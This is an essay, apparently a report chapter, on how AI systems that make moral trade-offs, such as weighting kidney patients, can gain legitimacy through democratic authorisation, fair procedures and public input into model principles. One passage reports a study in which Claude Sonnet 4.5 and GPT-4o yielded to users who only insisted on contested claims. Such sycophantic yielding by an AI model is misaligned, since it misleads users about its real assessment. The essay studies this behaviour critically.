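Published codes of AI ethics have the same weakness. Gabriel describes a review of 84 codes, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Most of the codes also came from richer countries, and companies had written more of them than any other group.

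Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance as a route to fair principles. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might come closer to that position than a person can, because it has learned from people of many identities and has no class, race or family of its own. But he recalls John Harsanyi's result that people who think they are equally likely to turn out to be anyone, and who maximise expected utility, will choose utilitarianism rather than Rawls's principles. Even an impartial chooser would therefore need a view about risk before choosing a weight.

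### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on theory

People who can't agree on a principle may still agree on what to do in a particular case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements" and thinks courts rely on them. Judges settle one case, treat that decision as fixed, and decide the next by analogy. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) proposes a similar way to give AI systems principles. When someone supports a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the person would mark the ones that fit what they meant. Researchers could then look for cases in which people with different principles reach the same decision.

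Owen and Nadia can agree on a range for w without sharing a theory, because they agreed on two of the pairs they used to test their machines. Both thought that 20 extra years of life outweighed two extra years of waiting, so w must be below 10. Both also thought that five extra years of waiting outweighed three extra years of life, so w must be above 0.6.

Unfortunately, 1, 2 and 3 all lie in that range, and the kidney goes to B instead of A if w is above 2. Deciding their case for A would set a precedent that w is below 2, but Nadia could ask who had the right to set it.

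Caputo borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between a rule's clear and unclear cases. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly excludes cars, but someone has to use discretion to decide whether it excludes bicycles or an ambulance. Caputo admits that his method would struggle with disputes that really are about values, and that someone would have to decide how much weight to give each precedent. A language model might also generate mostly typical examples and miss the unusual ones that divide people.

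People who agree on cases can also come to disagree when a new case exposes their different reasons. Two people who favour patients who have waited longer, but for different reasons, could make the same decisions for years and then disagree about a patient whose doctor forgot to put them on the waiting list.

### Democratic authorisation

If shared principles and agreed cases leave several options open, somebody has to choose among them. In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (2020), Johannes Himmelreich argued that how self-driving cars should behave is a collective decision, which neither a moral theory nor a survey can settle. People also have to ask who may legitimately make it. Pak-Hang Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) took a similar view of the choice between rival statistical definitions of fairness, and borrowed conditions that Norman Daniels and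 James Sabin designed for rationing health care. The conditions are that decision-makers publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people consider relevant, allow appeals and revisions, and have someone make sure they do all this.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. A committee could choose an excellent weight and apply it scrupulously, and still have no right to choose it. For Lazar, setting and enforcing an institution's norms is a form of governing, and the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation. If the public authorises the committee and can remove it, the public has some power over the people who exercise power over patients.

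Lazar argues that this works only if people can tell who has authority. Suppose a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't check that the constable is genuine, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give its constables authority.

People who hold power through algorithms therefore owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to people like B. Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether those in power are using it properly and have the right to it. This doesn't require explaining every decision or every technical detail. For the kidney formula, that would mean publishing the weight, who chose it, under what mandate, and how to challenge it.

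A language model makes this harder, because no line of its code contains the weight. In 2016, John Danaher worried that opaque systems could undermine the legitimacy of public decisions, because citizens could no longer understand how officials reached them. He called this the "threat of algocracy". Binns is more hopeful, because he thinks many decisions don't need an opaque model, and that knowing what goal a system serves can matter more than knowing how it reached one result. But he thinks people may conclude that a hospital's justification has failed if it can say only that a neural network produced the ranking.

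Democratic authorisation has a serious weakness for B, because very few voters need a kidney and the healthy majority could outvote long-waiting patients every time. Lazar's limits on how officials use power would protect B from arbitrary treatment, but they wouldn't stop B from losing the vote on w. Still, if the weight lies in the range that shared principles allow, and B can see it, argue against it and hope to change it, there is a good case that B shouldn't obstruct the operation and that the surgeon shouldn't falsify the record. By falsifying it, she would replace a choice that people can challenge with one that nobody knows she has made. A vote to give points for religion would not create these duties.

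### Does the authority belong to the machine?

Drivers must stop at a red light because of the traffic law and the public body that made it, not because the light has authority over them. Likewise, a machine that applies a published weight to patients has no authority of its own, and a surgeon who must follow its decision is complying with the hospital or the national transplant body. This fits the definition of legitimacy in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) as a relation between decision subjects and the decision-makers who wield power over them through automated systems.

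Some accounts of authority would be hard for a machine to satisfy on its own. David Enoch thinks exercising authority requires intending to give another person a reason to act and intending that person to recognise this. Nathan Adams thinks an authority must be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power to change what others have reason to do. A scoring formula has no intentions and can't take responsibility. People disagree about whether a language model could, but a hospital already has intentions and takes responsibility.

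The machine's authority is less clear when it chooses the weight as well as applying it. Legislators give juries authority without knowing what verdicts they will reach, so a public body could perhaps let a machine choose w. The body would need to set limits, publish the result and keep the power to reverse it. It would then be answerable for the weight even though the machine had picked it. The arrangement would fail for the same reason as the secret constables if nobody could find out which weight the machine was using.

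### One company's model in many countries

COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, informs decisions in the United States about whether to detain people before trial. Lazar points out that an individual once had to go through legislatures or courts to influence such decisions in many jurisdictions. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS could do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

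Hospitals in 30 countries might similarly use one company's language model to rank transplant patients. Each country's transplant body could have a proper mandate, but if an update made the model give less weight to time spent waiting, no country's public would have authorised the change. Any single weight would also suit some countries better than others if their views on waiting time differ as much as their preferences for saving the young did in the Moral Machine data.

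Companies could publish the principles they train their models on, and some do. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that a company's privately written constitution still leaves AI with a legitimacy deficit, partly because no political community backs it. The essay proposes that the public help write such a constitution and that special courts develop case law for it.

The simplest remedy for the hospitals would be to let each country set its own weight and forbid the company from changing it. Gabriel gives three reasons for not leaving everything to individual countries: some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies conflict over values, and a global technology may be hard to divide along borders. These are good reasons for common limits, such as a ban on counting race, but not for making Japan and Brazil use the same w.

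### Should a machine expose the disagreement?

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that AI should make moral disagreement visible instead of smoothing it over. A chatbot that agrees with each user never shows them a different view, even though it can seem to respect every view. They want models to state the limits of any view they express, point out conflicts of values, and change position only for good reasons.

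One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 scripted conversations in which a user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without offering new evidence or arguments. The model moved towards the user's view 73% of the time, and coders judged only 18% of its changes of position to be principled. For GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, the figures were 81% and 11%. Both models did worst on interpersonal and professional questions and best on factual disputes. The study was small, and newer models may behave differently. The coders also counted unclear cases as giving in, which probably made both models look worse.

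Neuman similarly worries that training may teach models to sound calm and recommend compromise, and that one moderate answer can hide how people fall into several camps with incompatible values.

Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the objection that their own proposal requires someone to decide what counts as a principled reason. Coders who accept only published evidence might dismiss a change of mind that rested on lived experience or an Indigenous tradition. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that showing people's rankings isn't enough. Preference data can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not why, so a reasoned disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Edelman, Tan and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to represent the reasons behind people's values, so that people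 can debate and perhaps reconcile them, though they admit this work is still mostly theoretical.

Sunstein's account suggests a more basic objection. Incompletely theorized agreements let people live together without settling the underlying theory. A machine that kept bringing up the theory could turn a workable agreement about cases into an argument about the value of life. Patients who would otherwise accept a ranking might oppose it once they learned that it depended on a disputed number.

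That is a reason to be selective about which disagreements a machine reports, but not to hide the one that decided the case. The hospital's system could show the surgeon and B that A ranks first at any weight below 2 and B at any weight above 2, and that the national body chose 1. B would then know which number to challenge and whom to ask to change it.

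## Do fair procedures and public participation win acceptance?

B now knows that the national body chose a weight of 1, and still thinks it should be 3. B might go along with the decision if the body chose the weight fairly. Research on police, courts and employers shows that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they feel heard and fairly treated, though this helps less when they see the issue as a matter of right and wrong. Hearings and explanations also make machines seem fairer, at least in hypothetical cases. Some AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but they haven't tested whether people who didn't take part find the results more acceptable.

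### Being heard and fairly treated

The psychologist Tom Tyler did much of the best-known research on human authorities. For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their experiences with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People's opinions of these authorities depended more on how fairly they thought officials had treated them than on whether they got the outcome they wanted. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported breaking the law less often.

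Tyler found that people judge a procedure largely by whether they could tell their side, and whether the decision-maker was neutral and polite and seemed to be trying to do right by them. B might therefore resent the decision less if someone at the hospital had listened to B describe the six years of waiting, even though B didn't get the kidney.

People who already respect the police may remember their encounters as fairer, so interviews can't show on their own that fair treatment causes acceptance. Experiments suggest that fair treatment affects how people judge a decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a target for a task. Students who could give their opinion beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but those who could speak only after the experimenter had fixed the target still thought it was fairer than students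 with no say did.

That result is a reason not to treat acceptance as evidence of legitimacy, because a hospital could placate patients by inviting comments it had no intention of using. Lind and Tyler explain the result by arguing that people value being listened to, even when it doesn't change the outcome, because it shows that their group respects them. If they are right, a machine might not have the same effect, since a courteous message from software may not show that anyone respects B.

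### When people see the issue as moral

The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that fair procedures have much less effect when people hold a view with moral conviction, meaning that they experience it as a matter of right and wrong instead of taste or custom. Researchers usually measure this by asking how closely someone's feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs. A person who opposes assisted dying because she thinks it is wrong holds her view with moral conviction, while someone who opposes it just as strongly because he thinks the safeguards would never work does not.

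Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle tested this with a real decision in a 2009 study. In January 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could not use drug laws to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted dying law. The researchers had already asked a nationally representative sample of American adults about their views on assisted dying, how much moral conviction they felt about it, and how legitimate they thought the Court was. After the ruling, they asked the same people whether the decision was fair and whether they accepted it.

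People's earlier views of the Court's legitimacy had little bearing on their reactions to its assisted dying ruling. This is evidence against the idea that respect for an authority makes people accept decisions they dislike. People with strong moral convictions thought the ruling was fair if they supported assisted dying and unfair if they opposed it, and these opponents didn't accept it. Their opinions of the Court also rose or fell depending on whether it had ruled their way.

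A survey of 727 Americans on the same issue found that people with stronger moral convictions about assisted dying had less trust in the Court to decide it. More religious people had more trust in the Court, so moral conviction and religious belief don't always have the same effect.

Tyler and Jaime Napier disputed Skitka's broader conclusion in 2008. They reanalysed some of her earlier data and found that fair procedures still mattered to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen replied that convictions still often override procedure. The 2009 study doesn't settle the dispute, because it measured respect for the Court as an institution, not whether people thought the judges had given both sides a proper hearing. Moral conviction probably weakens the effect of a fair procedure without always removing it.

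This dispute matters more for machines that make moral decisions than for most other authorities. A machine's verdict would be most useful on questions that divide people, and people often have moral convictions about those questions. A fair procedure would then help the hospital least on those questions. The Supreme Court had two centuries of prestige, which did little to win over people who thought assisted dying was wrong. A ranking system installed last year has no such reputation, and many people already doubt that machines should make moral decisions.

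Not every moral decision provokes moral conviction, though. B might prefer a weight of 3 only because it seems a sensible figure, as someone might prefer a tax rate of 30%, and a fair hearing could then be enough. A hearing will probably achieve much less if B thinks it is simply wrong to pass over someone who has waited six years.

### Do hearings and explanations help a machine?

Some critics of robot judges say that having your day in court means putting your case to another human. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments to see whether ordinary people agree. Participants rated the fairness of imaginary legal proceedings, which varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret.

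Chen and colleagues found that people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges when everything else was equal. They also found that a hearing and a decision that was easier to interpret each made the AI judge seem fairer, and in some circumstances people thought its proceedings were at least as fair as a human judge's. The human judge's advantage had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the decision to be than with distinctively human qualities. That is encouraging for designers, because accuracy can improve. But human judges can also hold hearings and explain their decisions, so some of the gap may remain when both do.

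In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that people expected an algorithmic judge to be faster and cheaper, but trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. They trusted the algorithm least when the case was emotionally complicated. Allocating a kidney is emotionally complicated for patients as well as technically complicated for doctors, so patients may be harder to reassure than hospital staff expect.

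Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman compared several procedures in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), using short descriptions of decisions companies made by algorithm. Notices and impact statements generally didn't make the decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal process helped when the outcome was bad, but most of that benefit disappeared when the algorithm had used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race.

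This result resembles Skitka's, in that people's views of the decision itself limited what procedure could achieve. It also suggests that an appeal would do more to reconcile B to a weight B found debatable than to one B found immoral. However, none of these participants had lost a real case, and they had less reason than B to look for faults in the procedure. A stronger test would first measure people's moral convictions, then have a machine make a decision that left them worse off, with or without a hearing.

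### Letting the public help write the principles

A hearing gives B a say in one decision. B would have more influence by helping to choose the principle before anyone applied it. People have made several attempts to let the public do this for language models.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

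In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rules are legitimate if people could agree to them in free and equal discussion.

| Project | Who took part | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals | An experimental model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own principles |
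| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices | OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec, and deferred or rejected others |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people in Britain, across several experiments | Wrote their opinions in small groups, then criticised the machine's draft statement | Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points |

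Participants in Anthropic's project voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". A program sorted participants into two groups of people who voted similarly, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The researchers used a cut-off score of 0.723 to choose which statements to keep, rather than keeping whatever most participants supported.

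Suppose that 65% of participants are in the larger group. If 98% of them and 70% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.69, so it fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, although it is less popular overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) correctly objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule, but the scoring protects a minority much better than a simple vote would, provided that the minority is one of the groups that the program finds. If the program finds only two groups, it could easily merge a small religious community into one of them.

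Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles: one used the public's and the other used Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, including disability, and was more willing to explain that the moon landing was real. The two models were about equally good at language and maths.

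Its answers to political questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. The public apparently wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views, so people who want a machine to copy majority opinion can't assume that the majority agrees with them.

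Groups using the Habermas Machine considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model wrote several possible group statements from the members' opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to pick a winner, then revised it after members sent criticisms. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The members never talked to one another, so the process was very different from the discussion Habermas had in mind. But it brought members' views closer together, and the statements reflected minority objections.

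### Agreement on principles, silence on the weight

Participants in Anthropic's project mostly agreed with one another. For a typical statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. But many of the statements were very general, such as that AI should be respectful, and the scoring method filtered out statements that divided the groups.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address how to trade off conflicting principles and left this to the model. Owen and Nadia would both vote for "years of life should count" and "waiting should count", and both statements would pass with high scores. The model would then set w by itself, but the public constitution would make that value look publicly approved.

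The same could happen with the Habermas Machine, because the easiest way to write a statement that Owen and Nadia both endorse is to leave out the number. Participants in the exercise that set weights for donor lungs did have to say how much each factor should count, and some groups disagreed sharply about this.

OpenAI's project got closer to trade-offs, because its participants ranked complete answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI also had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each answer in isolation,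 without weighing, for example, an adult's wish for erotica against children's safety.

### How much did the public decide?

How participants in such projects are selected matters more than how many there are. A common objection is that a thousand people can't speak for everyone, but a random sample of that size is enough to estimate a country's average opinion to within a few percentage points. Anthropic's project excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and it couldn't match its sample to the population by race. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States.

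Even a representative sample can miss the people a decision affects most. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, so a random sample of 1,000 adults would probably include none of them. The exercise on lungs had the opposite problem, because most of its participants had a direct connection to transplants. A hospital would do better to ask both the public and its patients, and report their answers separately.

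The organisations that ran these projects also decided what to ask. OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the answers that people ranked. Anthropic let participants write their own statements, but the researchers supplied 21 examples to start with and removed statements they considered irrelevant. One of the removed statements was that AI should report illegal activity, which the model couldn't do at the time. AI agents can now send emails, which makes such reporting possible, so the researchers might get a different set of principles if they asked again.

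Critics can also point out that consultation has changed little. The model with the public's principles was an experiment. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the list it used for Claude and credited this research, but that principle was one of dozens. OpenAI passed participants' preferences to its internal reviewers, who decided what to do about them. OpenAI says that changes are less likely to be adopted the higher they are in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

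According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

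A consultation can be sincere even if it leads to few changes. If people already agreed with the Spec 80% of the time, there was less to change. OpenAI also had a good reason to reject tailored political content, since someone who sees one persuasive message can't judge the effect of ten million. A transplant body might likewise overrule patients' preferences for good reasons, but unlike OpenAI, it can point to a public mandate when it does so.

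### Would anyone else accept the result?

None of the three projects measured whether people who hadn't taken part would accept a binding decision based on the results. Huang and colleagues had other people compare the helpfulness and harmlessness of the two models' answers, but those people didn't judge the principles or who had chosen them. Outside judges rated the Habermas Machine's statements as fairer than those of human mediators. Rating fairness is closer to measuring acceptance, but someone can think a statement is fair to both sides and still oppose a law based on it.

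OpenAI didn't check its final changes with the original participants, and acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they wanted. It also says that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy, because people may find it hard to follow.

A later OpenAI project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), tested whether one group's values predict what other people prefer. The original participants had written or rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid. The researchers then asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank new answers. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The result was similar for newcomers.

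The criteria therefore carry over to other people only to a limited extent. They predicted the group's average ranking better, at about 75%, but that doesn't help someone whose view is far from the average. Participants' criteria also conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the model to avoid religious commentary and another wanted it to include Islamic context. The shorter version of the criteria kept only highly rated, compatible ones, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

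Researchers could fairly easily test acceptance directly by showing people the same unwelcome decision and telling some that a company had chosen the rule behind it, and others that a thousand members of the public had. If the second group accepted the decision more readily, that would be evidence that public participation makes a decision more acceptable to people who didn't take part. Skitka's research suggests that the difference would be smallest among people with strong moral convictions, so researchers should also measure how strong participants' convictions are.

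### How companies write their principles now

Company staff still write the principles that matter most. Anthropic's staff wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to favour actions that a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept. This is close to Estlund's and Rawls's ideal, except that Claude has to estimate what people could accept without anyone asking them.

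OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar process. Anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. They also consider public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which influenced some changes, though the company said these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI doesn't think a smarter model would make such choices about values unnecessary, because intelligence alone "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

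OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users therefore have a good deal of control over how a chatbot answers them, but this doesn't help B when a hospital runs the model, because B isn't the user.

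The writer Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says few people would disagree with the five values, but the values often conflict. The piece also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers. If that criticism is right, the Spec has the same gap as the public's constitution, because readers can approve of every value without learning which one takes priority in a hard case.

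Publishing the principles at least lets people see and criticise them, but it doesn't guarantee that a model follows them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained on a constitution follow a particular principle in it. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models comply with the Spec, and admits that they still don't comply fully. A patient who had won a public argument for a weight of 3 would also need to know that the machine was using that weight.

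OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance its new Spec strikes, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). This is a better question than whether people like the five values, because it invites objections to the trade-offs. OpenAI will still decide which objections to act on, and people who commented may feel better about the Spec even if OpenAI acts on none of them.
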